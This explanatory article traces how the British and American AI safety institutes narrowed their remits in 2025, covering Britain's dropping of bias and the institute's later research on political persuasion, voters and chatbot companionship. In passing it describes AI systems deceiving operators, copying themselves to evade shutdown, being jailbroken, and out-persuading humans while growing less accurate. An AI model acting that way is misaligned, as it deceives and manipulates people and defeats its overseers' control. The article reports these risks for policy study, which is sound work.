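# The narrowing of government AI safety institutes' remits in 2025

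## What are AI safety institutes, and what were they first asked to study?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without the power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, during an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Japan followed within months, and several other governments have since set up similar bodies.

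In 2025 both founding countries renamed their AI safety institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) became the AI Security Institute in February. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both governments said in 2025 that the institutes would concentrate on security risks, and dropped bias and some other social harms from official statements of their work. How much this narrowed the institutes' remits depends on what the governments first asked them to study, and the founding papers are less clear about that than one might expect.

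### What an institute does

The institutes mainly test AI models, often before release, by setting them tasks that should reveal dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes such evaluations as central to the British, American and Japanese bodies. It lists four questions behind the tests that UK AISI had published by May 2024: whether a model could help with cyber-attacks, whether it had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone could use for harm, whether it could act by itself over many steps in ways people might struggle to control, and whether users could prompt it to ignore its safeguards (a jailbreak).

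Besides testing AI systems, the institutes do research and give advice. UK AISI, for example, has worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a given system is safe in a given setting. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of US AISI, described a similar mix of testing, guidance and research in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She acknowledged that it was unusual for one government body to do all three.

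AI safety institutes do not pass or fail models. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for UK AISI, said that the institute would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

Neither institute started with a legal right to see a model. The leading companies had pledged priority access to UK AISI's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute. Kelly likewise relied on promises that developers had made to the White House and through the G7 group of rich democracies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to compulsion. It required companies training models with roughly 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations or more to report on those models and their safety tests. But they had to report to a different bureau of the Commerce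 Department, which had not yet finished the rules in July 2024.

The institutes' lack of regulatory powers was partly deliberate. Kelly said her institute did not regulate because it had to stay nimble in a field that was so new and changed so fast. Araujo and colleagues add that a body without regulatory powers escapes much of the bureaucracy and many of the political fights that come with power over a large industry. They also think the threat of stronger rules later gives companies a motive to cooperate now. Britain has the further difficulty that American and Chinese firms, outside its jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models, as MPs pointed out in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

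Because the arrangement is voluntary, developers can stop cooperating. The MPs warned that goodwill does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents, and that it gives the state no way to insist when it disagrees with a developer about a model's safety. The arrangement was still voluntary in late 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge UK AISI highly effective but describe its access to unreleased models as under threat. The Trump administration settled the details of a set of voluntary hacking tests in August 2026, as Reuters reported in Rozen (2026), *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The following month the White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

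Both institutes began inside government departments that promote technology as well as address its risks. UK AISI was directly within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), while US AISI was within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency of the Commerce Department. The British government has since reorganised its departments, and the MPs quoted above now oversee a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Ministers created UK AISI through a policy paper, and NIST created US AISI at President Biden's direction, so later governments could redefine both institutes fairly easily.

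### Four kinds of harm

Arguments about an institute's remit, meaning the written statement of what it is to work on, mostly concern four kinds of harm.

Misuse is people deliberately using AI to do harm. For example, someone with little programming skill might get a model to write code to attack a company's network. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. A system might, for instance, copy itself to outside computers before its operators could switch it off.

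Societal harm spreads through ordinary AI use, often without anyone intending it. For example, a popular chatbot might give many people confident but false answers about how to vote.

Discriminatory bias is an AI system treating people worse because of race, sex, age or a similar trait. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program that courts in some American states use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, recounts an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that found Black defendants faced nearly twice the risk of a false high-risk label. But COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, and the institutes were set up to test frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A government can therefore take discrimination by AI seriously and still think that an institute for testing frontier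 systems is the wrong body to deal with it.

These categories overlap. Discriminatory bias, for example, is a kind of societal harm. In the British founding paper, ministers listed large-scale disinformation campaigns as a possible malicious use of AI and effects on democracy as a societal impact. A government could therefore drop societal impacts from an institute's remit and keep much of the same work under malicious use.

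### Britain's two framings in one week

Ministers gave UK AISI a very general mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from fast and unexpected progress in AI. It had three functions at first: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The detail was in a box of priorities for early evaluations, with four areas:

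- dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that could help people commit cyber-crime, acquire weapons or run disinformation campaigns;
- societal impacts, including psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased output, damage to trust in institutions, and systemic discrimination;
- the safety and security of the systems themselves, such as how easily an attacker could break their safeguards;
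- loss of control, including the ability to deceive operators or to replicate without help.

The written remit included bias as one item within one of four areas. The government expected to test for societal impacts partly after release, using data on how people used the systems and reports of things going wrong. It also thought the institute might build tools for finding bias in training data. Early evaluations would "likely" cover the four areas, and the government expected the list to grow.

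In her foreword to the paper, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, warned that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few." The paper did not give this danger its own area of study. Testing for damage to democracy might touch on it, but nobody assigned the institute to study who controls AI and what they could do with it.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the institute on 2 November 2023. In its press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government described an even broader scope, promising that the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely.

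Yet the same government had taken a much narrower line for the summit that ended that day. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction for delegates, covered two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. The government said it did not mean to play down misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but thought other forums could handle them best, including the Council of Europe and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For domestic policy, it pointed to its existing plans for AI regulation.

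The two papers define AI safety almost identically, as covering harms that are deliberate or accidental and that fall on anyone from an individual to the whole world. (The institute's paper adds "social" to the summit paper's physical, psychological and economic harms.) The summit's agenda was narrower than the institute's remit because the two had different jobs. The summit was a two-day meeting of about 100 participants, whose hosts wanted agreement on something new and did not want to duplicate other talks. The institute was meant to last and to inform British policy in general, so its broad remit is consistent with the summit's narrow agenda. Still, the argument for leaving bias to somebody else was already part of official British policy in 2023, at least for some purposes.

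### The American vision and its first products

The American equivalent came six months later, on 21 May 2024, when the commerce secretary Gina Raimondo released a strategic vision for US AISI as a second AI summit opened in Seoul. NIST's notice of the release, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, listed three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread its practice, and to support the institutions and coordination it needs. The goals give little indication of which harms count.

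The department's vision was more specific, naming risks to individual rights alongside those to public safety and national security. It also covered synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, sound, video and text, and risks to human oversight of AI systems. The mention of individual rights matters most for later events, because unfair treatment by an AI system is an obvious way to harm someone's rights. But it was a looser commitment than that of British ministers, who had listed "systemic discrimination" as something to test for.

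An interview with Kelly two months later shows how the institute interpreted its instructions. Asked what it focused on, she distinguished frontier models from uses of AI, such as deciding on loans or job applications, over which she said existing regulators already had authority. Discriminatory bias does some of its worst damage in lending and hiring, so in practice much of the individual-rights problem went to other agencies. Days before the interview, US AISI had published its first draft guidance, which covered misuse and contained seven objectives and 21 recommended practices for developers. Kelly's examples of the danger were faked depictions of events, stronger cyber-attacks, and help with chemical and biological weapons.

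The institute's first work was somewhat narrower than its written vision, and people outside government noticed. The work did not contradict the vision, though. With about a dozen staff, the institute could not start on everything at once, and guidance on synthetic content was due later in the year.

### The dispute over breadth

Critics were making opposing complaints about the institutes well before either renaming. Araujo and colleagues report that researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, argued that the standard test methods give too little coverage to bias and fairness, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects where people use it. A common complaint among American interest groups was that concentrating on safety at all would hold back innovation while China caught up.

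The fullest record of the first kind of criticism concerns US AISI. On 13 September 2024, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton brought US AISI's leaders together with academics and civil society groups. Alondra Nelson and Christine Custis of the Institute for Advanced Study moderated the session. Attendees included people from several universities, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the National Fair Housing Alliance, and RAND, a research organisation with long experience of defence work.

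According to the hosts' summary, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (Institute for Advanced Study, 2024), participants accepted that security risks could have far-reaching consequences, but they also wanted the safety institute to cover harms from present uses of AI. Some mentioned bias in language models and failures of AI in critical infrastructure such as the water supply. Part of the participants' argument was that present harms, if neglected, might create greater risks over time. That claim is about safety as much as fairness, so someone who cares mainly about severe dangers could accept it.

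One participant argued that safety depends on how a model interacts with people and its surroundings, and so is not a property of the model itself. If that is right, an institute that tests only models will miss some harms, no matter how many topics it covers. Others suggested that governments stop asking civil society for lists of harms and instead examine how AI, and talk about AI safety, affect who holds power.

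The session ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what they heard but not who said it, and the summary contains no votes or counts. The guests were academics and campaigners, who would be expected to favour a wide scope. The summary therefore cannot establish how common their view was. It does show that, four months after the department had put individual rights into the vision, informed outsiders still felt they had to ask for bias to be included. They also asked for the institute's mission to be made clearer.

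### Four things that can narrow

Saying that an institute "narrowed" can therefore refer to a change in at least four things: its name, its written remit, the research its staff actually do, or its funding and independence. Any of these can change without the others.

Names are the easiest evidence to observe and probably the least informative. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on the Chinese word that covers both "safety" and "security", uses the British renaming to illustrate, correctly, that the two English terms are not interchangeable. But "security" has itself been used loosely. In the 2023 founding paper, AI security meant protecting AI systems from attackers. By February 2025, ministers were using the word for national security and criminal misuse. Many people would take the new names to signal a concentration on severe dangers, but *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits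 of behavioural testing, treats them as part of a drift away from checking for catastrophic risks before release.

The remit is better evidence because it states what a government is prepared to be held to, but it is still only a statement of intent. The tests UK AISI published in May 2024 covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and jailbreaks. They had no separate heading for bias or discrimination, although both were then in its remit. The institute did list research on "societal resilience" elsewhere. But comparing the remit of 2023 with the research of 2026 overstates the change, because the research was narrower than the remit from early on.

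The institutes also differed in funding. The British government had put an initial £100 million into the taskforce, and it promised to continue the 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the need continued. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly, put this at about £50 million a year. US AISI had $10 million. On those figures, the American institute could not have paid for as much work as the British one, even with an equally broad remit. Independence also matters, because even a well-funded institute may avoid findings that embarrass the companies it depends on for access or the ministers it depends on for its existence.

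This distinction matters for a lesson that some people draw from 2025. They argue that AI risk wins political support when it is framed narrowly, as a short list of severe, security-related dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. Adding discrimination, misinformation, lost rights and shifts of power loses that support, they say, because these harms are politically contested and make the list less focused (the dilution objection). If they are right, we would expect the narrower institutes to have gained something in return, in budget, access to models, or freedom to report what they find.

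## What did Britain change in February 2025?

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Britain's new Labour government, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute stayed inside his department, DSIT, and gained no power to regulate. Kyle changed its remit through four texts in ten days: the speech, a press release, a letter to the chair of a Commons committee, and a written statement to Parliament. They differ on whether the institute was giving anything up.

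### The sentence about bias

In the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, UK ministers said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", wording that alarmed critics. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse.

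The 2023 founding paper listed biased output and systemic discrimination among the institute's early priorities, but not freedom of speech. The closest topics it listed were disinformation and manipulation, and the government did not explain whether "freedom of speech" meant those. Nor did the government mention privacy, psychological effects or trust in institutions, which were also on the list. Its press release therefore ruled out only bias by name and left the status of several other societal harms unclear.

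Kyle's own wording in Munich was weaker. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the institute's staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", since they were scientists and not politicians. A researcher could still measure whether a model ranks equally qualified job applicants differently by race without ruling on what society should call discrimination, although the two are hard to separate completely because anyone who measures bias must first choose a definition of fairness. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, his written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) was milder still, writing that the team's work "doesn't centre on" these subjects. Taken literally, that would let some peripheral research on bias continue. In his letter to the committee chair, dated the same day, he went back to "will not focus".

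These differences may not mean much, since ministers' offices often redraft the same lines for different audiences. Still, nobody could have worked out from the four texts exactly which research had to stop.

### New work on crime and defence

Kyle also gave the institute more to do. The largest addition was a team dedicated to criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute's founding paper had already listed cyber-crime among the abilities to test for.

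UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) shows that the institute was still advertising in July for someone to lead the team. In *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, a post from the same recruitment drive, the institute's staff named three developments that worried them: realistic fake audio, video and images; better planning by models; and AI agents that could keep a criminal scheme going with little human effort. They planned to identify the stages of a crime where AI would help most, then test models on those stages. They also planned to have experts play criminals, and to look for signs of misuse in anonymised records of how people use AI.

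In an early study, *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues worked with police and policy specialists to build multi-step tests based on romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. The institute ran 20,000 evaluations on 14 language models and found that they posed about the same risk as a basic internet search, according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026). "Uncensored" models that anyone can download were riskier than closed ones with safeguards. But the researchers tested only text, and no agents, so the study left out two of the three developments that the institute had said worried it most. The institute lists the study under "Societal Resilience", which suggests that its staff see fraud as a harm to society as well as a matter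 for the police.

British law bans making or possessing child sexual abuse images in any circumstances, so developers could not test directly whether their models would produce them. According to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the institute helped to shape legislation, introduced in November 2025, that lets the government authorise a few organisations to run these tests under strict conditions. The institute also worked with Thorn, a child safety organisation, to write a protocol for developers and for the platforms that host models.

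The second addition was a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, from an American research group, treats this as a turn towards military use of AI, although Kyle described only assessment.

### The agreement with Anthropic

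In the same press release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the agreement the day before. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore how AI could improve public services and scientific research. Anthropic would share data on how people use its models across the economy and continue its research with the institute on capabilities and security risks. The agreement was voluntary, had no legal force and did not commit the government to buy anything.

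None of this changed the institute's remit, but it made DSIT's position more awkward, because the department was now seeking to partner with a company whose models its own institute examined. Anthropic later announced that DSIT had chosen it to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for jobseekers.

### Had the institute always been about security?

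Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security "from the start", and Kyle's written statement said the team had always had these priorities. In an interview that Brooksl reported for ITN, Kyle said the new name was a way to "be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". On this account, he was correcting a name and remit that had misdescribed the institute.

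The institute's early published tests were mostly about security, but it had not always focused on security alone. Sunak had launched it with a promise to study social harms such as bias, and the Press Association, in LBC's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, described wider societal impacts as part of the institute's remit up to the day of the change.

This was more than a phrase in old government papers. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*, points out that the institute had invited applications for research grants on how AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce social biases when used in transport and emergency services. The invitation shows that the institute was prepared to pay for work on bias, though not that bias was a central concern, since grants can be a cheap way to cover subjects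 that an organisation's own staff neglect.

The additions also count against the claim that nothing changed. Kyle had just created a team and instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. He told ITN that the institute was "now starting" to do this.

I think the evidence best supports the view that existing security testing continued as before, while ministers withdrew a promise that the institute had only partly kept. The withdrawal still matters because, after February 2025, an MP or campaigner who found too little research on bias could no longer point to the government's own description of the institute's job.

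### Kyle's letter to the committee

Ten days after Munich, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which scrutinised his department. In the letter he gave reasons for the change that were not in the press release.

Kyle said the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", but he cited no survey or consultation. He may have been right, since people might well expect a government AI institute to work on weapons and cyber-attacks before anything else. But it is unclear from the letter whether the name or the work had been out of line. If the institute had always concentrated on security, only the name needed correcting, and there was no need to rule anything out.

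Kyle also repeated his instruction to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed." In Munich he had mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models had recently surprised the industry, and had praised American companies for taking security seriously. The institute can download and test an open model without permission, because the developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. To get early access to a closed model, it needs the developer's help, which a company outside the existing voluntary agreements has little reason to give. Kyle had told the Munich audience that Britain could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to judge how well the institute was carrying out this part of its new remit.

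Kyle still included loss of control in both the speech and the letter, but the press release omitted it. By October 2025 the official list looked fairly settled. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, a government written answer in the House of Lords, said the institute's subjects included cyber-attacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems.

The most important part of the letter for the remit is Kyle's assurance to Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias. He cited "initiatives like the Fairness Innovation Challenge" and work on AI assurance, which covers methods of checking that AI systems are trustworthy. This answered journalists and critics who had already asked who would look at bias if the institute did not.

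### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

The challenge was a small grant competition, which the government opened on 16 October 2023 with up to £400,000 in funding, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023). Sunak launched the institute more than two weeks later, so ministers had not created the challenge to take over the institute's work on bias. Four of the 75 submissions won funding, according to The Open University (2024), one of the winners. The final sum was just over £465,000.

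The government published the results in December 2025 as *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). In the project closest to the institute's own work, the company Coefficient Systems studied software for screening job applicants. It generated CVs with nearly identical qualifications, attached names associated with different ethnic groups and sexes, and had nine large language models rank them. The models showed racial and gender bias, but its direction varied with the job. One model favoured Black candidates and women for a post in human resources, and Asian candidates and men for a post in software engineering. A test that averaged over all the jobs could have missed much of this bias.

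King's College London examined a model that predicts cardiac arrest in hospital patients. The model did worse for people with short medical records, including younger patients and emergency admissions. Women were also underrepresented in its training data. The researchers redesigned the model and added clinical guidelines, and its performance then held steady for patients with little history. Clinicians agreed with the new version in about 90% of test cases.

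The Open University found varying levels of gender and disability bias in a system that predicts how its students are doing. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, tested a model that rates financial news as positive or negative. It found no significant gap between richer and poorer parts of the world, though adding an upbeat sentence or a large number could change the model's rating. The government's summary that every project detected some bias is therefore slightly overstated.

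This research was useful, but it was different work from what the institute had promised to do. Three of the four projects looked at specialised systems in a single setting, and none examined a leading company's model before release. There is a good case for looking for bias where people actually use a system, as the hospital project illustrates. The difference in budget matters less. The research's whole budget was less than 1% of the institute's estimated £50 million a year, but that comparison is somewhat unfair because nobody has published how much the institute spent on bias, and the amount may have been small.

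The challenge also ended in March 2025, at most five weeks after Kyle told Onwurah that it "supports" work on bias. When the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published his letter on 12 March as *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), the scheme was over or had less than three weeks to run. Kyle's sentence was true when he wrote it, but it did not indicate that the challenge was about to end.

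His other example, AI assurance, overlapped with the challenge. The junior minister Feryal Clark (2025) described the challenge as part of the department's assurance work in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 1 July about gender bias. She said that it had "recently concluded" and named no replacement.

### What ministers told Parliament

MPs kept asking about bias. On 26 November 2025, Kanishka Narayan, AI minister since September, answered a question about making developers disclose biases they discover (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). He pointed to data protection, competition and equality law, and to industry regulators. He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge in the past tense, again named no successor, and described the institute's contribution as work on national security. He gave much the same answer that day to a question about standard tests for bias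 in datasets.

By then, the government was in effect relying on existing law to deal with bias. This is a respectable position, because the Equality Act 2010 applies to an employer whether a person or a program rejects the candidate, and the equality and data protection regulators, which both supported the challenge, say they are continuing to work on AI. But the law relies on somebody noticing the discrimination and bringing a case. In a Commons debate in December 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), a minister said that equality and data protection law prevented AI-driven discrimination in decisions about jobs and credit. Sarah Russell, an MP and specialist equality lawyer, replied that she knew of no British cases about the kind of algorithmic bias she meant, and would be delighted to see some.

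Parliamentarians pressed harder on 25 February 2026, when Narayan gave evidence for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Lord Murray of Blidworth raised the discriminatory outcomes of an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions had used to look for benefit fraud. He said the government learned of the problem because outside organisations challenged it. Narayan could not recall whether the system was an AI model or simpler statistics, and offered to write to the committee.

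Baroness Chakrabarti asked about checks before release, after three regulators had told the committee that none of them could stop a new AI product from going into use. Narayan replied that most British rules apply after release, and that the government had built the institute to assess models beforehand. He meant this as reassurance, but on bias it is nearly the opposite, because Kyle had told the institute not to focus on that subject.

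Onwurah, attending as a guest, asked whether anyone had reviewed regulation for gaps in how it deals with AI. Narayan said he had not seen a review covering AI as a whole, though his department had found and acted on a gap in online safety law concerning chatbots.

Onwurah then asked Narayan why the institute's name had changed. He warned that his account was second-hand, since the decision came before his time. He said that AI increasingly had implications for national security, that the institute had "increasingly concentrated its work" on them, and that the name probably helped to recruit people with a national security background. A year earlier, Kyle and Hogarth had said the institute was about security from the beginning, whereas Narayan described one that had moved towards it. The chair was short of time and went on to the next member, so Onwurah had no chance to ask which account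 was right.

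## Did Britain's institute stop studying harm to society?

UK AISI has published more research on harm to society since February 2025 than it did before, including what was then the largest study of how AI changes people's political opinions. It has published no study of discriminatory bias since it was renamed, but staff had largely moved on from that subject a year before ministers ruled it out.

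### Societal research before the renaming

In February 2024 the institute hired Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to lead its work on societal impacts. *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) set this out as one of the institute's four areas of testing, along with misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards. Summerfield's team was to study how talking to AI systems affects people, and what people use the systems for at home and at work. Hogarth also announced that Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in auditing algorithms for bias, would not continue as a research director, which left the societal research under a cognitive neuroscientist. Hogarth said she was leaving the role partly to concentrate on other projects, so it would be a mistake to infer much from her departure.

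The institute had studied discriminatory bias at the start. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes two experiments that staff prepared for the Bletchley summit in November 2023. One repeated earlier academic research on image generators with newer and more varied models. The newer models produced better images but still reproduced the stereotypes. When prompted for "a poor white person", some still produced mostly non-white faces.

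In the other, more original experiment, staff invented profiles of teenagers with various hobbies, school interests and personalities, and had a language model recommend careers to them as if it were their friend. They varied each teenager's sex and the parents' jobs. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat in 93% of cases and a historian in 4%. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. Unlike many earlier tests of bias, this one was designed to measure bias that could plausibly harm the user, in this case by lowering their earnings.

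Apart from these two experiments, the institute appears to have published almost no research on discriminatory bias. In the same paper, it said its next societal studies would focus on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's wellbeing and beliefs. That was a year before the renaming and five months before Labour came to power, so neither Kyle nor his government can have caused the change.

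Little of the new research appeared in 2024. Ududec (2024), a researcher at the institute, said in the talk *Update from UK Gov's AI Safety Institute* that societal impacts were among the first things the team had built tests for. But the test results the institute published that May included none on societal impacts. Its main publication on the public's relationship with AI that year was a survey on whether people want chatbots to seem human. Most respondents thought AI should avoid expressing emotions and disclose that it is not a person.

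Bias returned briefly as a possible subject for grants in October 2024, when the institute invited researchers to apply for money to study "systemic" safety. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* defines this as the wider risks that arise when society uses AI, beyond what any one model can do. The guidance for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), suggested topics in ten sectors, including elections and the media, jobs, education, finance and the law. As Meyer noticed, it raised the reinforcement of social biases under emergency services and transport. It also included a question about how existing power dynamics affect people's reliance on AI. The scheme excluded attempts to improve the output of models themselves, so a project to make a frontier model less biased would presumably not have qualified.

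The institute announced the grant winners in April 2025, seven weeks after its renaming. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 300 teams applied and 20 won grants of up to £200,000 each. The winning projects covered a broad range of topics for a new security institute, including AI training for union workers, the use of AI by judges, privacy risks from smart wearable devices, and disinformation that might cause public disorder after a security incident. No project had bias or discrimination in its title, although researchers studying courts or local government might well come across both. Outside reviewers and an expert panel assessed the bids before the institute made the final selection. The institute did not publish the losing bids, so it is impossible to tell whether the new remit hurt proposals about bias or whether there were few good ones.

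### The research agenda of May 2025

Three months after the renaming, the institute published its first full account of its research priorities. Kyle said that it showed how the institute was "safeguarding our national security", according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by a trade association for technology companies. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six kinds of risk:

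- cyber misuse;
- dual-use science;
- criminal misuse;
- autonomous systems that act without meaningful human oversight;
- societal resilience, which covers risks from the widespread use of AI across the economy and society;
- human influence, which covers manipulation, persuasion and deception of people by AI.

The last two are mostly about harm to society, and the institute described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025. Staff planned to track how businesses and individuals use AI, through data, interviews and field observation. They would also model risks such as heavy dependence on AI, market instability caused by AI agents, disruption to jobs, and floods of AI-generated content. They would prioritize sectors where people encounter AI in ways they "cannot necessarily control or consent to." That description fits programs that screen job applications or benefit claims, but the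 list of risks does not include discrimination.

In their work on human influence, staff planned to study overt persuasion, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and subtle influence for commercial or political purposes. Much of this continued the research on beliefs and wellbeing that Summerfield's team had announced in early 2024.

The institute gave three criteria for choosing subjects: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government research body is best placed to deal with it. These criteria leave a good deal of room for choice. Discriminatory bias arguably fails the last two, since simple software can discriminate, as COMPAS did, and many universities study the problem. But many universities also study emotional attachment to chatbots, which the institute kept as a subject.

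### Experiments on persuasion

The human influence team has produced the institute's most substantial societal research. Gausen (2025), a member of the team, said in the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that the team had run experiments with nearly 100,000 people by December 2025. About 16,000 of them played games in which they had a reason to keep a secret if they thought they were talking to an AI. The AI systems were better than humans at getting them to reveal the secret.

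The largest project was about politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults for three experiments, published that December in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, then rated the statement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

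Model size mattered less than many people had feared. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect on opinions. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same size but with different later training, differed in their effect by 3.5 points. Giving a model personal information about the user added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. In one experiment, more than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

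The researchers checked over 466,000 factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The AI Security Institute's own account, *How do AI models persuade?*, warns against concluding that false claims are more convincing. A model that adds more and more facts may simply run out of reliable ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues also had a political reason for asking about size. If only the largest models were very persuasive, the few organisations that control them could become even more powerful. The results make that less likely, but they raise the concern that many more people could run a persuasion campaign. With extra training, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

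All of this happened in paid surveys, and the institute acknowledged that people might not choose to sit through a long political argument with a chatbot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later partly addressed this by measuring real donations. It compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had weeks to prepare and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

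The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, coached debaters matched it.

### Chatbots and voters

The institute's study of elections was more reassuring. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the July 2024 general election. They found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of all eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look into politics or current affairs before the election. The 13% may be a little high, because only 9% of respondents named chatbots when asked separately about their sources of political information.

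The researchers then ran trials with 2,858 people. Participants looked into two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19), most of them with a chatbot and the rest with a search engine. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by about the same amount. The chatbot users finished slightly faster. The result held even when the researchers instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed.

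This is hard to reconcile with the persuasion experiments. The difference may be partly because these participants were looking things up for themselves, while those in the persuasion experiments faced a model arguing for one side. The AI Security Institute concluded in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* that fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". It noted that the research covered one country, one election, short sessions and only a few models.

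The voter study is a test of what ministers meant by "bias or freedom of speech". Luettgau and colleagues asked people who had used chatbots for politics whether the chatbots seemed politically slanted. Most (62%) considered them neutral, and the rest were not significantly more likely to see a left-wing slant than a right-wing one, or the reverse. The institute published this seven months after the government had said the institute would not focus on bias. Evidently its staff could still publish on political bias, at least in passing, though they had carried out the survey well before the renaming.

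### Emotional dependence

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people spend a month with an AI that tries to befriend them. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. In one randomised trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered further questions a month later.

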